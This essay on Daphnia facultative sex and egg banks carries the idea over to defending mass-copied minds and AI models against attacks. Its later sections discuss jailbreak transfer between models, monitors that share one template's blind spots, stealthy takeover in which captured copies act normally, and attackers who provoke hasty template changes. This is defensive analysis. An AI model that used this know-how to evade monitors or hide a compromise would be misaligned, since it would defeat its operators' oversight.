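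A water flea that switches to sex after an attack produces new genotypes without any information about which ones the parasite can't infect. In contrast, a sensing cell switches to a type that already suits the new conditions, and an immune cell makes a defence that has worked before. The water flea can use the attack as a cue for when to produce variety, but the useful genotypes still become more common only through selection.

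### An illustrative calculation

The figures in this calculation are illustrative, not measurements. Costs and losses are fractions of a population's normal size or output.

Permanent variety costs c a year, for example because some of the types grow slowly. Attacks come with a yearly chance of a. With triggered variety, the population loses Lₜ in an attack and also pays d to change over. False alarms cause f further changeovers a year. With permanent variety, it loses Lₛ in an attack. Triggered variety is cheaper when

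a(Lₜ + d) + f·d < c + a·Lₛ

Lₜ depends on how far the attack spreads before the response takes effect. If the attack starts in one of a million clones and the number it has reached doubles at each step, it reaches 0.1% of them after 10 steps, 3.3% after 15 and all of them after 20. The table uses c = 0.01, d = 0.05, Lₛ = 0.1 and no false alarms, and counts every clone the attack has reached as lost.

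| Steps before the response works | Clones lost | Triggered variety is cheaper if the yearly chance of attack is |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | Anything above zero, or zero |
| 15 | 3.3% | Anything above zero, or zero |
| 16 | 6.6% | Below 64% |
| 17 | 13.1% | Below 12% |
| 18 | 26.2% | Below 4.7% |
| 19 | 52.4% | Below 2.1% |
| 20 | 100% | Below 1.1% |

If the response takes 15 steps, triggered variety always does better than permanent variety, because the 3.3% loss and the 5% changeover loss add up to less than the 10% that permanent variety loses. If it takes 20 steps, triggered variety does better only when attacks are rarer than about one a century. The first ten doublings do almost no damage, but a population that notices the attack at step 10 still loses everything if its response takes ten more steps.

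The calculation adds up average losses, so it understates the harm of large losses to a lineage that has to regrow from its surviving clones, which it can't do if none survive. If an attack leaves one clone in a hundred, triggered variety has the lower average loss when the yearly chance of attack is below about 1.1%. If we compare long-run growth instead, as in the earlier example of bet hedging, triggered variety is better only when that chance is below about 0.2%.

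The formula also doesn't account for permanent variety making attacks less likely to take hold. Boots and Best (2018), in *The evolution of constitutive and induced defences to infectious disease*, point out that a permanent defence stops an individual from passing the infection on, while an induced one only shortens the time it is infectious. Permanent defences therefore also protect neighbours. In their model, when parasites castrate their hosts, as *Pasteuria* does, dense populations should invest relatively more in permanent defences. The induced defence in the model is recovery from infection, not the production of new genotypes, so the result applies to sex only by analogy.

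In the table's example, this extra benefit is fairly small. If permanent variety halved the chance of an attack, the limit at 18 steps would fall from 4.7% to 3.8%. The benefit would be larger if permanent variety also made each attack much smaller, as genetic diversity seemed to do in the outdoor tanks stocked with *Daphnia*.

### False alarms and failed responses

With these figures, one false alarm every five years does as much harm as keeping variety at all times, since 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. At that rate, triggered variety is better only if the response works before about 5% of the clones are lost.

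Earlier warnings can make this problem worse, because a more sensitive alarm usually reacts to more harmless events. Suppose attacks come once in 50 years on average. A fast alarm that limits the loss from an attack to 3.3%, but also goes off falsely every other year, leads to an average loss of 2.7% a year. A slow alarm that lets the loss reach 26%, but goes off falsely only once in 20 years, leads to an average loss of 0.9% a year. Permanent variety leads to a loss of 1.2% a year, so it does better than the fast alarm but worse than the slow one.

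Crowding, which makes *Daphnia* reproduce sexually, would be a poor sign of disease because a pond can be crowded without an epidemic. *Pasteuria* spores are a more direct sign, but they had no effect in the experiment by Duncan, Hall and Little, and only some clones responded to water from infected neighbours. Even a useful signal might therefore prompt a response in only some of the clones in a pond.

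A response can also start in time but fail because none of the new types resists the attack. Suppose the response normally limits the loss to 3.3%, but in one attack out of ten it fails and every clone is lost. The average loss is then 13%, and triggered variety beats constant variety only if the yearly chance of attack is below about 13%. Without these failures, it did better at any rate of attack. So the population must not only respond quickly but also still carry the variants it needs.

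### Offspring that arrive after the epidemic

In *Daphnia*, the delay usually includes a winter, so resting eggs do nothing to limit the current epidemic, and Lₜ is the whole loss the epidemic causes. At Leitholm in 2003, Duncan and colleagues saw *Daphnia* numbers fall sharply when infection peaked in July. New genotypes that hatched the next April would have been too late for that summer's epidemic.

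The delay is even more serious when the parasite castrates its host. Auld and colleagues argue that early epidemics sterilise many females before they can reproduce sexually. An infected female may therefore lose the ability to respond before the epidemic is obvious.

Eggs that hatch next year can still be useful if the parasite returns, and the sexual offspring from Leitholm resisted the following year's parasites better than clones did. But if epidemics come every summer, a female doesn't need to detect them. She would get the same advantage by producing resting eggs every year in response to day length and crowding. A special response to infection would be most useful if epidemics were irregular but tended to continue the next year once they appeared.

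Parasites also keep adapting to the active clones during the delay. This could help the dormant offspring if the parasites specialise on those clones, but harm any offspring that share the clones' variants.

### Ponds with a single founder

Sex can only combine variants that are already present. This is a severe limit for the *D. magna* living in rock pools on islands off south-western Finland, where each pool holds about 300 litres of rainwater on average. *Genetic Drift Shapes the Evolution of a Highly Dynamic Metapopulation* (Angst, Ameline and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 20% of the pools contain *D. magna*. Each year, around a fifth of these populations die out and animals colonise about 5% of the empty pools, so out of 100 pools, roughly four lose their population and four gain one.

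In about 90% of cases, a single animal founds the new population, and her clonal descendants fill the pool. Every mother and father then has the founder's genes, so mating is equivalent to self-fertilisation. *Inbreeding and adaptive plasticity* describes how researchers deliberately produced self-fertilised families of *D. magna* by getting cultures of a single clone to produce sexual eggs.

The variety that such sex can produce depends on the founder's genotype. If she is AaBb, her sexual offspring can have any of nine genotypes at these two genes, but if she is AAbb, they are all AAbb. Suppose that only animals with two copies of the a allele resist a parasite. An Aa founder and all her clonal descendants would be susceptible, but a quarter of her sexual offspring would be resistant. If she were AA, sex would produce no resistant offspring unless a mutation or an immigrant introduced the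 a allele to the pool.

Repeated sex also uses up the founder's variety. Each generation of self-fertilisation halves, on average, the share of genes at which an animal has two different variants. If that share is 20% in the founder, it is about 5% after two sexual generations. Different offspring become fixed for different variants, so the population can keep more variety than any one animal, but only from variants the founder already had.

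Angst and colleagues sequenced DNA from 60 of these populations and found less genetic diversity in younger and more isolated ones. Immigration probably explains much of the difference. When immigrants mate with residents, the offspring can be fitter than purely local animals because the immigrants bring working copies of genes that are faulty in the local population.

New populations also often die out. *Extinction hazards in experimental Daphnia magna populations* cites field studies in which nearly half of the populations less than a year old disappeared. Pajunen and Pajunen, who did that fieldwork, suggested a lack of genetic diversity as one possible cause and rapid changes in the pools as another. The high extinction rate is therefore consistent with a need for existing variety but doesn't prove it.

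### Resting eggs as a store of older variety

A population can also store variety in resting eggs. Some of these eggs don't hatch in the first spring, and the sediment of some lakes and ponds contains eggs from many different years, which biologists call an egg bank. If a fifth of the remaining eggs from one summer hatched each spring and none died, about 11% would be left after ten years. Genotypes that disappeared from the clones in an epidemic long ago could still return from the egg bank.

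Eggs can survive for long periods in such a store. *Rapid evolution leads to differential population dynamics and top‐down control* uses *D. magna* from the sediment of a Belgian fish pond dug in 1970. The researchers took eggs from layers formed before the pond had fish, during heavy stocking in the late 1970s, and after stocking declined around 1990. Some of the eggs must have survived for at least 16 years. The population had adapted strongly over this period, so the older layers preserved animals suited to conditions that had since changed.

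The store of eggs combines features of triggered and permanent variety. Its genotypes exist before the attack, so the population doesn't have to create them quickly. They also don't compete for food or slow the growth of the active clones, although mothers gave up clonal offspring to make the eggs. In the calculation, a store would reduce the yearly loss from keeping variety and make a response less likely to fail for lack of useful types.

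Storing variety in resting eggs doesn't remove the delay. The eggs need a period of harsh conditions, such as cold or drought, before they will hatch, according to *Inbreeding and adaptive plasticity*. A summer epidemic doesn't provide those conditions, so *Daphnia* can't draw on its stored variety when parasites appear. Some of that variety returns each spring, whether or not there has been an attack.

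Old variety is not always useful either. Eggs laid before an epidemic can bring susceptible genotypes back into the pond, as happened at Leitholm. These eggs are most valuable when parasites have adapted to recent clones and lost the ability to infect older ones. If the same parasites are still common, the population may do better with the descendants of last year's survivors.

The Finnish rock pools generally lack even this protection. *Desiccation of Rock Pool Habitats and Its Influence on Population Persistence* explains that shallow pools have no thick layer of sediment and so no long-lasting egg bank. If one clone founded the population, its eggs contain only that clone's variants and any later mutations. New variety has to come from other pools. According to Angst and colleagues, most migrants come from small pools, which dry up more easily and expose their resting eggs to wind and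 animals that can carry them elsewhere.

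## Diversifying copied minds only after attacks appear

People who run minds in many identical copies could imitate an organism that clones itself until parasites attack. They would run many copies of a few templates, the stored minds or models that the copies start from, until they detected an attack. They would then vary the templates so that a method that had worked on some copies would no longer work on the rest. This proposal is an inference from the biology of facultative sex.

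In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson describes a world in which such copies do most of the work. An em, or brain emulation, is a computer model with the same connections as a particular human brain. An employer could train one em for a job and copy it a million times. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) also consider mass-produced minds, but focus mainly on the claims they could have to resources and influence.

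The biology is weak evidence that diversifying copied minds only after attacks appear would work, because genes that make organisms reproduce sexually when in poor condition can spread without protecting the population. Evidence from computer security is more relevant.

### How far one attack carries

Copies of a template share its weaknesses. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a single malicious prompt can make every AI agent built on the same language model fail at once, and that their agreement can then be mistaken for reliability. Copies still differ in what they have recently read or remembered, so an attack that works on one copy may fail on another.

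Attacks can also carry over between related models. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) compared language models from three families. Within a family, attacks carried over more often between models with similar internal representations of harmful requests (a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match). Between families the correlation was −0.34, so an operator couldn't rely on a similarity score alone to choose the safest replacement from another family.

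*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that attacks on a model's internal representations did not carry over to other models, whereas attacks in ordinary text are known to. Modest differences between templates might therefore stop attacks on internal representations, but stopping text attacks could take larger differences.

### What random variation can stop

In *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (1997), Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley argued for varied software because anyone who finds a way into one computer can use it on every computer with the same configuration. They proposed varying whatever a program's specification leaves open, such as where it keeps things in memory.

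Forrest and colleagues tested this on a buffer overflow, an attack in which overlong input spills into neighbouring memory and changes what the program does next. The attacker has to know the exact distance between two places in memory. They modified a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program, to add a random 8 to 64 bytes to the larger blocks of memory. A known attack on a Linux printing program then failed. The change barely affected the speed of two test programs but increased the use of one type of memory by an estimated 10 to 15%.

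This was one attack on one program, and there were only eight possible amounts of padding, so a persistent attacker might guess the right one. Forrest and colleagues also acknowledge that random variation can't remove a weakness in what a program is designed to do. An em could believe a convincing lie no matter how its software was arranged in memory. Protection against lies, bribes and misleading instructions would need templates that differ in knowledge or judgement, and those are much harder to vary at random without doing damage.

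### Changes on a schedule and changes after detection

Moving-target defence means repeatedly changing a computer system so that what an attacker has learned about it goes out of date. The changes can follow a schedule or respond to signs of an attack.

Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Investigating the Application of Moving Target Defenses to Network Security*, simulated both methods on a network of five virtual machines (simulated computers sharing hardware). The attacker had to get through two of them to reach a database on a third. Each attempt took 100 units of time. Scheduled changes replaced machines with fresh ones at fixed intervals. The network could also detect attempts that strayed from its permitted routes and replace the machine they came from. The table gives the number of successful attacks in 1,000 runs.

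| Chance of detecting a stray attempt | No scheduled changes | A change every 200 units | A change every 100 units | A change every 50 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 616 | 399 | 181 | 40 |
| 15% | 276 | 166 | 72 | 16 |
| 50% | 32 | 17 | 5 | 2 |

Detecting half of the stray attempts worked about as well as making a change every 50 units, and combining the two worked better than either alone. With only 15% detection and no scheduled changes, more than a quarter of the attacks succeeded.

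The simulation makes detection look better than it would be against a careful attacker. The simulated attacker tried every machine it could, which raised many alerts. An attacker that kept to the permitted routes could still have reached the database without raising an alert. The simulation also had no false alarms.

It also did not test diversity, because the fresh machines differed from the old ones only in their identity and address. Replacing a machine removed the intruder, but the new machine had the same weakness that had let the intruder in. The results are therefore relevant to when to respond, but not to whether a different template would resist the attack.

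A physical test also supports combining the methods. *Evaluating Performance and Security of a Hybrid Moving Target Defense* (2022) reports that changes triggered by alerts stopped the later stages of attacks, against which scheduled changes alone are of limited use. More frequent changes somewhat reduced performance.

### When an attack spreads faster than the response

Suppose an attack spreads through a million copies as it did through the clones in the earlier calculation, with each doubling taking a minute. If the operators notice it at 10 minutes and need another 15 to alter the template, they are too late. If they could install a ready-made replacement everywhere within two minutes of noticing the attack, they would lose about 4,100 copies, or 0.4%.

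Someone who can send the same message to a million copies at once could capture most of them before any monitor reacts, without the attack having to spread from copy to copy. Diversifying the copies afterwards would then help only against the next attack. Parasites in a pond can't attack this way, because their spores have to reach each host separately.

Operators can stop the copies while they prepare new templates, which a pond population cannot do. This limits the damage if the monitors are quick enough, but it also stops all the work, so an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the service would have succeeded.

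### Attacks that stay hidden

A policy of waiting for attacks to appear does nothing about those that stay hidden. *FLIPIT* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2012) models this problem as a game of "stealthy takeover", in which an attacker periodically takes complete control of a system and its owner doesn't immediately find out. A captured mind could likewise keep working normally until the attacker had captured enough others. If the operators made new copies from a captured mind, they would spread the attack.

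An end to probing can even be a warning sign. In a simulation from Wellman and Prakash's *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of an Adaptive Cyber-Defense Scenario*, some defenders reset any server that an attacker had stopped probing, since the attacker might have stopped because it already controlled the server. Some simulated attackers countered by continuing to probe servers they had captured.

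Adding monitors may not help if they are copied from the same template as the workers. If five monitors each miss a fifth of attacks, together they miss about one in 3,000 when their misses are independent, but still one in five when they are identical and miss the same attacks. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) similarly shows in a mathematical model that adding monitors built on the same AI model does not reduce their shared blind spot. A triggered policy therefore needs some permanent variety, at least among the monitors.

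Scheduled changes work against hidden attacks because they don't depend on an alarm. But according to *FlipThem*, which analyzes a version of the takeover game with several systems, regular resets are a good choice against an attacker who doesn't adapt and a poor one against an attacker who does. An adaptive attacker can presumably learn the schedule and strike just after each reset.

### Where the new templates come from

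A *Daphnia* population founded by a single female can produce only the variety she already carried, and templates derived from one mind may be limited in the same way. A hundred ems copied from one person might all fall for the same trick, even if they were trained for different jobs. Training them on different experiences would add some variety, but nobody knows how much of it would hinder an attacker.

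When developers train smaller AI models to imitate a large one, a process called distillation, the smaller models can inherit its weaknesses. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports growing evidence of this and argues that the usual tests of individual models can't tell a varied group from one with shared weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that even models with separate origins may share vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways.

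The diversity of a set of templates is hard to measure. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the result depends on which models and questions researchers include, and on how much agreement they would expect from independent models. Two otherwise dissimilar models may both fail a question simply because it is very hard. For this purpose, operators could measure only how often attacks that work on the current template also work on each possible replacement.

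### False alarms and provoked changes

Even a very low rate of false alarms adds up across many copies. If a million copies each read 100 messages a day and one message in ten million sets off a false alarm, there will be ten a day. Changing every template after each one would be far more disruptive than keeping several templates in permanent use.

The operators could wait for several alarms of the same kind. Suppose they act on the twentieth alarm, and the monitors detect one captured copy in ten. About 200 copies will have been captured by then, compared with about 10 at the first alarm. If the number of captured copies doubles every minute, waiting delays the response by a little over four minutes. The operators could also limit the response, as the simulated network did when it replaced only the machine identified in an alert.

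Wellman and Prakash show that an immediate response can deter attacks when detection is accurate. In their simulation, an attacker's first probe of a freshly reset server captured it about 5% of the time, and a tenth probe in a row succeeded about 39% of the time. A defender who reset the server after every probe wiped out that progress. Probing was then no longer worth the effort, so the attacker's best strategy was not to attack. But this defender detected every probe and had no false alarms. Wellman and Prakash note that missed probes would give the attacker a foothold and that false alarms could cause too many needless resets for the strategy to be worthwhile.

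When each reset greatly reduced the defender's payoff, some versions of the game had a second, opposite stable outcome. The attacker probed so often that the defender would lose more by protecting the servers than by giving them up, so the defender stopped protecting them.

Diversifying copies only after an attack is risky because an attacker may want to provoke the change. Repeated fake attacks could exhaust the operators or lead them to ignore alarms. They could also push a million copies onto a hastily made template that is easier for the attacker to capture. A parasite usually gains nothing by making its host have sex, so hosts have probably faced little selection to resist such tricks.

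### Changing a mind in place

*Daphnia* has to wait for a new generation, and usually a winter, to get new genotypes, whereas software can change while it is in use or after a brief stop. Wertheizer and colleagues altered five language models so that their internal representations of harmful requests moved away from those of another model. This took 15 to 30 minutes per model and didn't require examples of attacks. Afterwards, at most about 1% of the attacks designed for other models worked on the altered ones, down from 36% for the model that improved most.

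Attackers who could work directly on the altered models still succeeded fairly often with some methods. A new template may therefore resist the current attack but not a later one designed for it. Parasites similarly adapt to a host genotype once it becomes common.

If operators understand how an attack works, they can fix the weakness it exploits in every copy and leave the copies identical, instead of varying the templates. Sex can't do this, because it shuffles genes without any information about the parasite. Variety is most useful when nobody understands the attack yet, or when there are probably several other undiscovered weaknesses.

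A new template needs checking before it is used. When Wertheizer and colleagues applied their main change at full strength without extra safeguards, it spoiled the model's ordinary answers. One existing defence made 77% of a model's harmless answers incoherent, which the usual tests would miss because they count only refusals. In a pond, faulty offspring die and healthy ones multiply, but an employer can't release a thousand untested minds and wait to see which ones fail, particularly if a faulty one could do serious harm.

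Diversifying minds that are already running may also harm them. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, argue that some digital minds might be sentient or have other grounds for moral status. Altering such a mind while it runs could change its memories or values without its consent, and replacing it might amount to killing it. When a water flea reproduces sexually, her offspring have new genotypes but she keeps her own. The closest equivalent would be to leave existing copies as they are and start new ones from different templates, but the existing copies would then stay vulnerable. The person whose brain became the template could agree to changes in advance, though it isn't clear that this would bind copies who have since lived different lives.

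### The case for permanent variety

If several templates are always in use, an attack that works on only one of them can't capture every copy, however fast or well hidden it is. Permanent variety can also reveal attacks. *N-Variant Systems*, by Cox, Evans and colleagues, describes a design that gives the same input to several variants of a program and checks whether they behave differently. To go unnoticed, an attacker has to capture all the variants with one input. Minds would be harder to compare than programs, because two healthy minds often give different answers to the same question.

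Permanent variety may be less of a burden for copied minds than for animals. A *Daphnia* mother loses clonal offspring each time she has sex, but an employer trains a template once, however many copies it runs. Suppose training a template costs as much as running 10,000 copies for a year. Nine additional templates would add 9% to the first year's running costs of a million copies, but only 0.09% for a hundred million. The operators would also have to test and update all ten templates, and would face continuing costs if the additional ones were worse at the job.

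Variety helps against only some kinds of loss. If each template has a 5% chance of containing a weakness the attacker can use, the expected share of copies captured is 5% with one template or with ten. With ten independent templates, the attacker has almost no chance of capturing every copy, but the chance of capturing at least some rises from 5% to about 40%. Ten templates are safer when losing everything is much worse than losing a tenth. They are more dangerous when one captured copy is enough to do the damage, for example because every copy knows the same password.

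### Tested templates in store

A mixed policy would keep a few templates in use at all times and hold others in reserve, already trained and tested. The reserve would resemble a *Daphnia* egg bank, except that operators could draw on it at any time of year.

*Reasoning about Moving Target Defense in Attack Modeling Formalisms* (2022) divides the resources needed to change a system into those for generating the alternatives, storing them and switching to them. Keeping a reserve lets defenders do the slowest work, making and checking the alternatives, before an attack. Storing a mind that isn't running should take few resources compared with running a million copies. Only the switch has to happen during the attack, so the attack has less time to spread and a faulty template is less likely to go into use.

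The same study recommends that two successive configurations ideally share no weaknesses. Operators could therefore test every stored template against known attacks and list which ones resist each attack. If a new attack appeared, they could deploy several stored templates at once, since one might resist it even if nobody could predict which.

The reserve would need regular maintenance. A template stored for five years would lack five years of training and might have weaknesses that the others no longer have. Running a few copies of each stored template on ordinary work would keep it up to date and show whether it could still do the job, but would also give attackers a chance to study it. Some templates would therefore have to stay out of use entirely. They would also have to sit on machines that the working copies can't reach, because a captured copy with access to the reserve could corrupt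 the replacements.
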